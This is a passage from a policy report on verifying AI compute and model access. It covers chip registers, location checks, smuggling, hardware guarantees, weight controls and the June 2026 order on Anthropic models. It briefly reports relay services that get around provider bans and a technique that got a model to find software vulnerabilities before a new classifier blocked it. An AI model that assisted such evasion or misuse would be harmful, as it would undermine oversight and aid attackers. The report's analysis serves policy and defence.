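### Can BIS enforce it?

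Lawyers disagree about whether BIS has the legal power to regulate rented computing. Before the rule came out, a Baker McKenzie lawyer told The Information that it was "widely acknowledged" that BIS could not enforce such a regulation. The practical objections would remain even if the courts sided with BIS.

First, BIS depends on information from people who may not have it or may not want to share it. Katten warns that an opaque reseller, or a company under Chinese control, can push a data centre in an allied country over the limit. The rule addresses this with a presumption of knowledge, which makes it risky for a seller to proceed when its questions go unanswered. Katten suggests that operators also include audit rights in their contracts, and the right to suspend or end the service. These steps should work against careless operators but are much weaker against a customer with convincing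 false papers, because the data centre will answer every question in good faith and the seller will have a complete file.

National Law Review objects to the claim that the 2023 rule always covered rented computing. For years BIS had told companies that cloud services in general were not covered. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a 2009 opinion, which BIS repeated in 2014. BIS replies that the phrase "for an entity" was never limited to the company receiving the chips, and it invites companies in violation to report themselves.

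The old opinions don't settle the argument, since they came before the 2023 rule. The May 2025 guidance is more awkward for BIS because it came after the rule and described training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of military use. That would be an odd description if such training was already forbidden whenever the customer was the main user. Companies that relied on the guidance now have to choose between admitting a violation and hoping that BIS will not pursue one. Katten advises them to talk to a lawyer before reporting anything.

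It is also somewhat unclear who in the government supports the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it. BIS still has to process licences and investigate violations. It has since published an FAQ on its website, which may clarify some of the rule's wording.

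Smugglers are a separate problem because they lie about where the chips are going or never apply for a licence. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee in July on suspicion of falsifying documents, and later indicted nine people over servers smuggled to China. The licences and monthly reports for Southeast Asia should give BIS better records of who was supposed to receive the chips. Checking whether the chips are still with those recipients will require on-site inspections or chips that report their own location.

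## Could all of a recipient's AI compute be verified?

Inspectors could probably count nearly all the AI chips a recipient declares, using methods that exist now or could be ready in about a year. They would have a fair chance of finding a very large hidden data centre, but little chance of finding a small one. The hardest task is learning what the chips are computing, because the hardware that could prove it to an outsider is still in development.

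Success at one of these tasks helps little with the others. Even a perfect count of the chips in registered data centres wouldn't reveal unregistered data centres or what any chip is computing.

Two studies from 2026 compare the available methods. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assessed ten methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. They rated each method's maturity, the access it requires, and its effectiveness against state-backed organisations, companies that buy through shell firms, and professional smugglers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April, draws on research since 2022 to sort 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Neither study tested the methods, so the ratings are informed judgements.

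| Task | Method | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Readiness (April taxonomy) | What the recipient reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count declared chips | On-site inspection | High | Deployable now | The building and its inventory |
| | Serial-number register | Not rated separately | Near-term | Who owns which chips |
| | Random return requests | High | Not covered | A few chips, for a few days |
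| | Location check by signal delay | High | Near-term | Rough distance from a known server |
| Find undeclared chips | Power monitoring | Not covered | Deployable now for coarse detection | Electricity use |
| | Trade-data analysis | Not covered | Deployable now | Nothing beyond customs records |
| | Intelligence | Not covered | Not covered | Whatever foreign agencies discover |
| Learn what chips do | Audits of cloud use | Medium | Deployable now, from billing records | Each customer's usage |
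| | Metering on the chip | Not covered | Needs research and development | The number of operations |
| | Tamper-evident "guarantee" hardware | Not covered | Needs research and development | The facts it is built to prove |

All ten of Avellar and Grunewald's methods start from a known chip, customer or cloud operator. That suits export enforcement, but full-scope verification would also require searching for unknown ones.

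### Counting declared chips

Verifying a count of a recipient's chips would require a register to check it against. The register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and be updated whenever the chip changed hands. Registration could start at the factories, since fewer than two dozen worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or better in 2023.

The United States has no such register. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but these show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, not how many it has today. Only data-centre operators in one approval scheme have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. A government that ran a full register would also know who owned the world's computing power, and the April taxonomy cites warnings that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse that knowledge.

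With a list of declared chips, inspectors don't need to check every one. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing. Each chip picked at random from the list has a 99% chance of being there, so the chance that 300 picks are all there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Checking 300 chips therefore gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The same number of checks would work about as well for a million chips with 1% missing.

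One percent of a million chips is 10,000, enough for a serious AI project. Under the rule of November 2026, a data centre needs a licence once it supplies Chinese companies with the equivalent of 758 H100s. Inspectors would have to check about 3,950 of a million chips to have a 95% chance of noticing that 758 were missing. They face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

The sampling only works if the operator can't predict which chips inspectors will choose or pass off fakes as real ones. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left. Finding the correct stickers on 300 sampled chips therefore wouldn't prove that the chips were real.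 A stronger check requires each chip to respond to a coded challenge using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, but this takes longer and the chip has to be running.

An inspection also shows only where a chip was on one day. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre, where inspectors saw them, and then shipped them to China.

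No sample, however large, can reveal a chip that was never on the list. Inspectors who checked all 100,000 declared chips would find every gap among them but would learn nothing about an undeclared chip in another building.

#### Returns and video

Inspectors could ask the owner to send chips to them instead. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would name particular serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time.

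Recalling 300 chips a year would disrupt a large fleet only slightly. One American research centre with 1,056 Nvidia chips already replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults, and the recall would add another 0.3% in a fleet of 100,000. But it would remove 30% of the chips at a site with 1,000, so inspectors would have to spread the sample across a whole company or country. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise counterfeit chips.

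Video inspection is cheaper than a visit, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it only "medium" because AI can now generate convincing live video of a server room. They suggest that the inspector direct the camera and give staff unexpected instructions.

The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not be enough, so they would let accredited private auditors carry out many of the checks. No accreditation scheme exists yet, and auditors would have a reason to be lenient if exporters could choose and pay them.

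### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a signal takes 1 millisecond to go from the server to the chip and back, the chip is within 150 km of the server. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 100 km. The 150 km limit is safer for verification because it depends only on the speed of light, while the 100 km limit holds only if the signal used ordinary fibre all the way.

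Cables rarely run straight and equipment takes time to respond, so the chip is usually closer than the delay implies. The method is still accurate enough for many export rules. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,000 km from mainland China. If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away and can't be in mainland China. But only a narrow strait separates Singapore from Malaysia, and the method isn't precise enough to show which side a chip is on, let alone which data centre it is in.

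The check also works only when a chip is switched on and connected. A chip that doesn't respond might be broken, in a warehouse or on its way to a smuggler, and someone has to find out which. An adversary who interferes with the network or takes over a checking server can also distort the result. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method's effectiveness as "high", which they define as difficult for even state-backed organisations to evade. That seems generous for a method nobody has tried against a determined state. The April taxonomy is more cautious, calling the software version "near-term" and placing versions with strong protection against tampering in the research stage.

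Location checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The taxonomy's figure is less than $1 million over several years, although both estimates come from the same earlier study by Brass and Aarne. At $30,000 each, about 400 chips would cost $12.5 million. The checks also reveal very little about the owner's business, since the server measures only the chip's approximate distance and receives no information about its work.

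### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking

As of 4 December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some kind of tracking, but the Chip Security Act was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The final text had not been published, and neither chamber had passed the package, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

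The Act may require less than its supporters suggest. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that location checks are only one of several mechanisms the department could choose. Another is "periodic" on-site audits, and Rehman objects that an operator who can predict an audit can prepare for it. The objection is sound because the sampling calculation above also depends on surprise. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version would not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and would let the department waive some requirements. Eastland describes the version in the defence package as calling for either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

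Even a strict version would be item-specific, since it would not cover the recipient's other chips.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

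Nvidia's own conduct has since weakened the association's argument. On 30 November it said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

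The software has limits as a verification tool. Nvidia's technical introduction presents it mainly as a way for owners to monitor power, temperature and faults. It can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor the older generation that includes the H100 and H200, but without that proof of identity. The requirement also leaves out companies that own chips for their own use. Nvidia has not disclosed what will happen to customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

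#### Malaysia

In July 2025 the trade ministry of Malaysia, which imports high-performance American AI chips, announced that companies needed a permit and had to give 30 days' notice before exporting or transshipping them. Smugglers can evade this rule by not declaring their shipments.

More recently, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. His appeal suggests that the government doesn't routinely receive those names. If so, it could not compile a full national declaration today.

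### Finding undeclared chips

Nobody knows how many smuggled chips there are. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 CNAS report by Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate covers only one year, so the total number smuggled must be larger.

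The office of Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At $30,000 a chip, $800 million would buy about 27,000 chips, which fits the lower part of the CNAS range. This rough estimate is a minimum because it counts only discovered networks.

#### Power

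Hidden chips still need electricity, about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100. A site with 100,000 H100s would need 140 megawatts and would be hard to hide from utilities, satellites and infrared cameras. But 758 H100s would need only about 1 megawatt, which an ordinary factory might use. The 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would have needed about 3.4 megawatts.

Smaller projects are even harder to detect. BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to the April taxonomy. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, roughly what 107 H100s draw.

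Electricity records also can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The taxonomy found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms, so inspectors can't yet tell how suspicious a given reading is. Power monitoring is best for choosing which sites to visit.

#### Trade records

Customs records can show chips moving through countries that have little apparent use for them. The taxonomy describes statistical methods for identifying these intermediaries and rates the methods as deployable now. They require recipients to give up little confidentiality because governments already collect the data. But customs categories mix AI chips with many other electronic parts, and an unusual pattern in a country's imports doesn't show inspectors which building the chips are in.

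Sales records are more useful once somebody has found the chips. After Bloomberg reported that Nvidia Blackwell hardware was in a Shanghai data centre, such records helped to establish where the servers had come from. Their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia.

Even a major Nvidia customer, the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed, faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

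#### Informants and intelligence

People who work with hidden chips may report them. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information and protect them from retaliation by employers. It would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. These measures could help expose smuggling by private companies, whose employees could collect a reward, but they seem less likely to expose a secret government project, whose staff would risk prison by reporting it.

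Intelligence agencies would have to look for those. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that they watch for unexplained new buildings, industrial sites that someone could convert into data centres, front companies, and AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour.

The IAEA also depends on intelligence from governments, but it can assess a tip before it asks for access. Chip controls have no neutral body to do that. To get access to a building it suspected, the United States would have to show the recipient some of its secret information or ask the recipient to trust it. A condition of supply that covered undeclared chips would therefore need a procedure for requesting inspections of suspect sites, and none of the American rules contains one.

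### Knowing what the chips are doing

Cloud operators already know a good deal about how customers use their chips, because they have to send them bills. Avellar and Grunewald propose that they report each large customer's total computation twice a year. The calculation is simple:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40% of their peak speed completes about 10²⁴ operations. If the operator can't measure the actual speed and has to assume 40%, the true total could easily be 50% lower or higher than the estimate.

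Even an exact total of the compute used doesn't show whether the customer trained one model, ran many small experiments or answered questions from the public. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. They rate that check "low", because a front company can claim to be in any business.

Software can distinguish some kinds of computing work by their patterns of power use and network traffic. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to the April taxonomy, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers trying to deceive them. Identifying training also doesn't show whether it is permitted. To judge that, an inspector would need to know something about the data or the resulting model, which are the things companies most want to keep secret.

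#### Metering on the chip

Chips could count their own operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could falsify their readings. By one estimate in the taxonomy, leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop a reliable meter, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If the firms had started in December 2026, inspectors could not rely on such meters until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

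A more ambitious design adds a "guarantee processor" in a sealed case with the AI chip. It would record what the chip did and issue signed statements about it, for example that a training run stayed below a limit or used a particular set of data. Inspectors could check these statements without seeing the model. This is the most promising way to verify compute use while protecting commercial secrets, but working versions strong enough for a treaty don't exist.

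#### Tampering

The owner of a chip can take it apart, and CNAS warns that commercial security features generally don't protect against a well-funded attacker with the hardware in hand. The taxonomy therefore recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering, much as the IAEA's seals do, instead of hardware that nobody can break. Altering thousands of chips one by one would be very expensive even for a state, and inspectors making random checks would have many chances to notice.

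Sabotage at the factory is more dangerous because it can affect a whole batch. Testers can again defend against it by sampling. If they examine one in every 1,000 finished devices, they have about a 63% chance of catching at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000.

Recipients would also have to trust a design that might contain a hidden weakness useful to American intelligence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses using two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. In its illustrative figures, this raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The arrangement might be acceptable for a treaty between great powers, but a smaller buyer would still depend on hardware made by others.

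Some designs would let the supplier control chips as well as verify their use. With offline licensing, a chip uses up a licence as it works and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. A supplier could then disable a data centre by refusing to renew, whereas the IAEA cannot switch off a reactor. Governments that might accept inspectors are much less likely to give a foreign state the power to disable computers that their hospitals or banks use.

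Even perfect meters could miss some dangerous uses of AI. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need much computing power. A state could pursue them with fewer chips than any practical system would track.

### How chips compare with nuclear material

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few plants can make weapon-usable material | Few factories make advanced chips, but they sell them in large numbers to ordinary businesses |
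| Measurability | Radiation identifies the material, but liquids are hard to measure exactly | Inspectors can count chips exactly, but need the maker's secret key to identify them |
| Number of sites | About 1,400 facilities and other locations under IAEA inspection | Most chips are in large data centres, but a few hundred fit in an ordinary building |
| Reuse | A reactor uses up its fuel, which leaves traces | A chip can change tasks in minutes and keeps no reliable record |
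| Rental | No close equivalent | Customers can use chips in another country |
| Domestic production | Comprehensive safeguards cover it | Exporters' records leave it out |
| Earlier stock | The state must declare it when safeguards begin | No rule requires a full declaration |

Chips are easier to count than plutonium in a reprocessing plant because they are separate objects. An honest operator with good records should be able to account for every chip.

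Inspectors can identify plutonium from its physical properties, whoever made it, but they need the manufacturer's cooperation to identify a chip. The main manufacturer, Nvidia, is an American company with its own commercial interests. An international inspectorate would have to rely on Nvidia's keys and software or develop its own.

Nuclear material also retains evidence of its past, as the samples from North Korea showed. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that didn't, so inspectors can reconstruct what it was used for only from logs kept at the time.

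Because companies can rent chips in other countries, it is unclear what "all of a state's compute" would include. A complete count inside Malaysia would include chips that foreign companies rent there, but would miss chips that Malaysian companies rent in Japan. Comprehensive nuclear safeguards use both territory and control to define what they cover, which works because a state can rarely use a reactor it doesn't control. For chips, inspectors would need one record of the hardware in each country and another of each customer's use worldwide. A country's own government could order the hardware record, but the record of use would need cooperation from cloud operators in many other countries.

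Domestic production creates a different gap, because a register that begins with Nvidia's sales will not list chips from the recipient's own factories. Inspectors would have to visit those factories and track the specialised machines inside them, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes. This gap matters most for China, because few other recipients make advanced AI chips.

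Chips sold before any rule takes effect are a problem everywhere. The same proposal, by Aarne and Petrie, would begin with a census based on chip makers' records and existing government registers. They expect very high coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most data-centre chips and already have to keep export records. They concede that no census could prove that a government had no secret data centre, since a government can press companies to falsify their records. They hope to reduce the computing power left unaccounted for to about what people could assemble from gaming chips, which they would exempt.

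That may be optimistic for countries on smuggling routes, where the records are worst. Owners could install location-check software on some older chips and might return others for refitting, but smugglers will do neither. The remaining chips should matter less as they age, provided that no new ones are smuggled in. Meanwhile, a supplier could demand a census before approving the next large shipment.

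## What would such conditions mean for access to AI models?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can record what each customer does with it and can cut a customer off within hours. No reactor supplier or chip maker has that much control after delivery, so item-specific verification is easier for models than for fuel or chips. Full-scope verification is harder, because it would also have to cover other companies' models, including open ones that the customer can download and run unobserved. From January 2025 to November 2026, the United States had a control on exporting the weights of the most capable models but never enforced it. Providers set most of the conditions that customers must meet today.

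### Three forms of access

Most customers send requests to the provider's servers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which connects the customer's own software to the model. A customer that wants its data to stay in its own country may instead contract with the provider to have the model's weights installed in a data centre there. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download.

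| | Provider's servers | Weights hosted abroad under contract | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can see | Requests and answers, for as long as it keeps them | Whatever the contract and the host allow | At most, who downloaded a copy |
| What it can withdraw | All access, within hours | Updates and support, but the weights only if the host cooperates | Nothing that people have already downloaded |
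| Item-specific verification | The customer's use of that model | The security of the copy and the host's usage records | The customer's own machines |
| Full-scope verification | All the customer's AI activity, most of it invisible to the provider | The same | The same, including any hidden copies |

Checking every use a customer makes of the supplied model is still item-specific, like tracking one consignment of fuel through every reactor that burns it. The equivalent of comprehensive safeguards would cover everything the customer does with AI, whoever supplied the model. A government could also verify the supplier by checking all of its customers. Checking them matters most when the weights are in a foreign data centre, because the host might sell access to a company the supplier would have refused.

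The substitution argument is weaker for models than for fuel. A tonne of uranium can go into only one reactor, whereas a customer can make as many copies of an open model as it likes. Giving the customer access to an American model therefore doesn't free an open one for other work, though it may free some chips, since the provider's servers do work that the customer's own machines would have done.

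A better reason to look at a customer's other models is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. A provider may notice suspicious requests, but it can't see a model trained on the answers. A condition that covered any such model would resemble the "contamination principle" that France proposed for nuclear exports in 1975, and would be much narrower than full-scope verification.

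### The control on model weights

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) required a licence to send a closed model's weights to any other country if training the model had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 8,000 years to do that many operations, so a developer would need about 32,000 of them to finish in three months.

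The control exempted open weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even above the threshold, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. If a developer would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match the best open model, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have needed no licence. The control would have covered a narrower range of closed models each time someone published a better open model.

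Oddly, the exemption would have let a developer publish its best weights for the whole world without a licence, even though it would have needed one to send them to a single hospital in Brazil. BIS stated that the rule did not prevent intentional publication. A control that prevented it would have been a far larger intervention, and it would not have stopped Chinese developers from publishing models trained without American chips.

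For companies based outside the United States and 18 allied countries, BIS would normally have refused a licence. Companies from those 19 countries could store the weights elsewhere, except in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, if the data centre met strict security conditions:

- An outside assessor had to certify its security every year against US federal standards.
- It needed a constant guard patrol, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and no windows in the main server area.
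- The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used.
- Staff with unescorted access had to pass background checks.
- Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract them in six months or less, the connection had to be a narrow, secured API.

The six-month test was demanding, because a thief could copy a trillion-parameter model in that time at only about 63 kilobytes a second. This assumes one byte per parameter, which makes the model a terabyte in size.

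These conditions would have made theft harder, but BIS would have learned little from them about what customers did with the model. The rule also did not restrict API access, so a foreign company that could not obtain the weights could still have used the model. BIS said it would restrict API access abroad only if it imposed equivalent limits on computers in the United States.

The rule did cover some products of American exports. If a foreign company trained a model in a data centre with controlled American chips, the weights could also need a licence, as could later modified versions. But the rule did not cover models trained entirely on other chips, so even this provision fell well short of full scope.

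Swanson's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the objections BIS raised when it abandoned the rule in May 2025, such as red tape and diplomatic friction. None was specific to weights, and they applied better to the limits on chips. The control on weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies to make what the law firm Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions" about compliance. BIS removed it in its November 2026 chip rule without replacing it. The new rule affects model access only indirectly, through its checks on data centres' customers.

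### What providers require

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed conditions. It doesn't offer its services in certain countries, including China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. A firm in Singapore that is 60% owned by a Chinese company can't become a customer, even if all its staff and computers are in Singapore. Anthropic's reasons included distillation and the risk that such firms would have to help their home government's intelligence services.

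The Free Press Journal described "transfer station" services that get around the ban by passing requests from China through Claude accounts registered elsewhere. Anthropic answered that it continually looks for such accounts and closes them. It also described itself as the only leading AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms wherever they are incorporated. If so, a firm that Anthropic refuses may be able to buy a similar model from one of its American competitors.

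Anthropic also checks some users' identities. According to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*, people who want certain capabilities may have to submit a passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, compares the two and holds the images, which Anthropic can view when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data. The check can establish who opened an account, but the operator of a relay service could pass it with a genuine passport and then resell access.

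The strictest limits apply to models that are good at hacking. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic has also worked on separate biology safeguards for Fable 5.

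When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it agreed to let the Trump administration screen users, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). OpenAI described the screening as a short-term step before a broader release.

All these conditions are item-specific. They concern who the customer is and what it does with the provider's model, and none requires the customer to disclose which other models it uses.

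### The order of June 2026

The American government has only once used export law to restrict access to a model on its provider's servers. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

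According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not comply by blocking only foreigners because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore cut off all users worldwide, including Americans.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The order also contradicted the department's long-standing advice that remote use of software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce relied partly on its power to control emerging technologies, and it could argue that a model able to write working attack software poses the risk this power exists to address. That is a reason to control access,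 but it doesn't explain why using a model over a network counts as exporting it.

The department exempted some trusted partners for Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the whole order four days later. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique that prompted the order, a way of getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. It also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report serious misuse. In the letter lifting the order, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

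The result was almost the reverse of the nuclear arrangement, in which inspectors examine the buyer. Here the government tests the supplier's product before release, and foreign customers cannot secure access by accepting inspection. The law firm article *License To Model* (Mondaq, 2026) warns that businesses abroad may lose access to American models they depend on. That risk would also weaken a full-scope condition, because a foreign customer has less reason to open all its AI activity to inspectors if it can lose the access it gets in return in an afternoon.

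### A hospital with two models

Suppose a hospital group in Thailand summarises 20,000 patient records a day with an American model hosted on the provider's servers. Its researchers also use an open Chinese model on the hospital's own machines to study drug-resistant bacteria.

Under an item-specific condition, the provider would check who owns the hospital group and who holds its accounts. It could look for unusual volumes of requests and run classifiers to find dangerous requests. An inspector could start with these results and read the text only when something looked wrong.

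Even this reduces patients' privacy. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for the model so that it can investigate misuse. If the hospital used Fable 5, the provider would hold material from about 600,000 record summaries at any time. If classifiers wrongly flagged one request in a thousand and a person reviewed each one, strangers would read 20 patients' records a day.

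A restriction by nationality would also affect staff. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of their AI users. A hospital in Ohio, for example, might have had to check its nurses' nationality before letting them open an AI summary.

A full-scope condition would extend to the Thai group's research. The hospital would have to declare the Chinese model, any versions its researchers had trained further, the machines that ran them and the people who used them. To judge whether the work was dangerous, inspectors might need to see unpublished results and the bacteria's genetic sequences. If the researchers also used patients' samples, inspectors could see genetic data from people who had never agreed to share it with a foreign government.

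The hospital could reduce this burden by running an approved classifier on its own machines and reporting only the alerts. But the classifier would cover only the copy of the model the hospital connected to it. A second copy of a one-terabyte model would fit on a portable drive. Running it would take at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so two ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough. The servers would draw about 22 kilowatts, far too little for power monitoring to distinguish from the hospital's other equipment.

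The item-specific checks would cover only the record summaries, so they would reveal nothing about the bacteria research. The full-scope checks would reveal the declared research, but they would seriously intrude on privacy and could not rule out undeclared research. The American supplier also has a weak claim to inspect the bacteria research, because summarising records contributed almost nothing to it. The claim would be stronger if the hospital had trained its research model on the American model's answers.

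### Do open weights defeat such a condition?

A customer that can download a model and run it unobserved may have little reason to accept inspection in return for access to another. This objection is probably right about the hospital's record summaries, because an open model can do such work well enough. The hospital would sooner switch than show its research to inspectors. An inspection condition might then drive away many harmless customers and leave the supplier knowing less about how people use AI than it did before.

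The June order provides some evidence for the objection. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report that had prompted the order. Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, identified the same ones as Fable 5. Kimi and every other model tested also produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its product was not unusually dangerous, but if the tests were sound, the order withheld capabilities that foreigners could already get by downloading an open model.

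The same tests don't show that open models match the best closed ones. Anthropic says the technique in the report exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, and that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. In late 2026 the best open models were still some months behind the best closed ones overall. A customer that needs the most capable system for a difficult task therefore can't replace it with an open model, and may accept conditions that the hospital would reject.

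The supplier has leverage only until a comparable open model is available. If that takes six months, a customer that refuses inspection has to wait about that long. The delay can help in cybersecurity, because defenders with early access can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. It helps less against biological misuse, since few new defences against a pathogen are ready in six months. In either case, the supplier would have to keep moving the condition to its newest models, as the Diffusion Rule would have done automatically.

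A customer could accept inspection of everything it does with the best closed model and use an undeclared open model for work it wants to hide. The open model would be weaker, but full-scope verification would still be incomplete because it missed the hidden work. Open weights therefore undermine a full-scope condition much more than they undermine an item-specific condition on the most capable closed models.

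They also do less to hide a very large project. If one copy of the trillion-parameter model needs 13 H100s, a thousand copies running in parallel need about 13,000 H100s and about 18 megawatts of power. A state could get the weights for free, but it would still have to buy, rent or build the chips.

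## Would suppliers hold together, and by what right could they ask?

Chip suppliers could probably impose strict inspection on most buyers today, because nearly all the best AI chips depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Their right to do so is much weaker than that of nuclear suppliers, because most nuclear buyers signed a treaty that provides for inspection by an international agency, while buyers of AI chips have to follow rules that the American government wrote without them.

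### When would a buyer agree?

A buyer accepts inspection if the value of the supply (*V*), less the cost of being inspected (*C*), is greater than the value of its best alternative (*A*):

*V* − *C* > *A*

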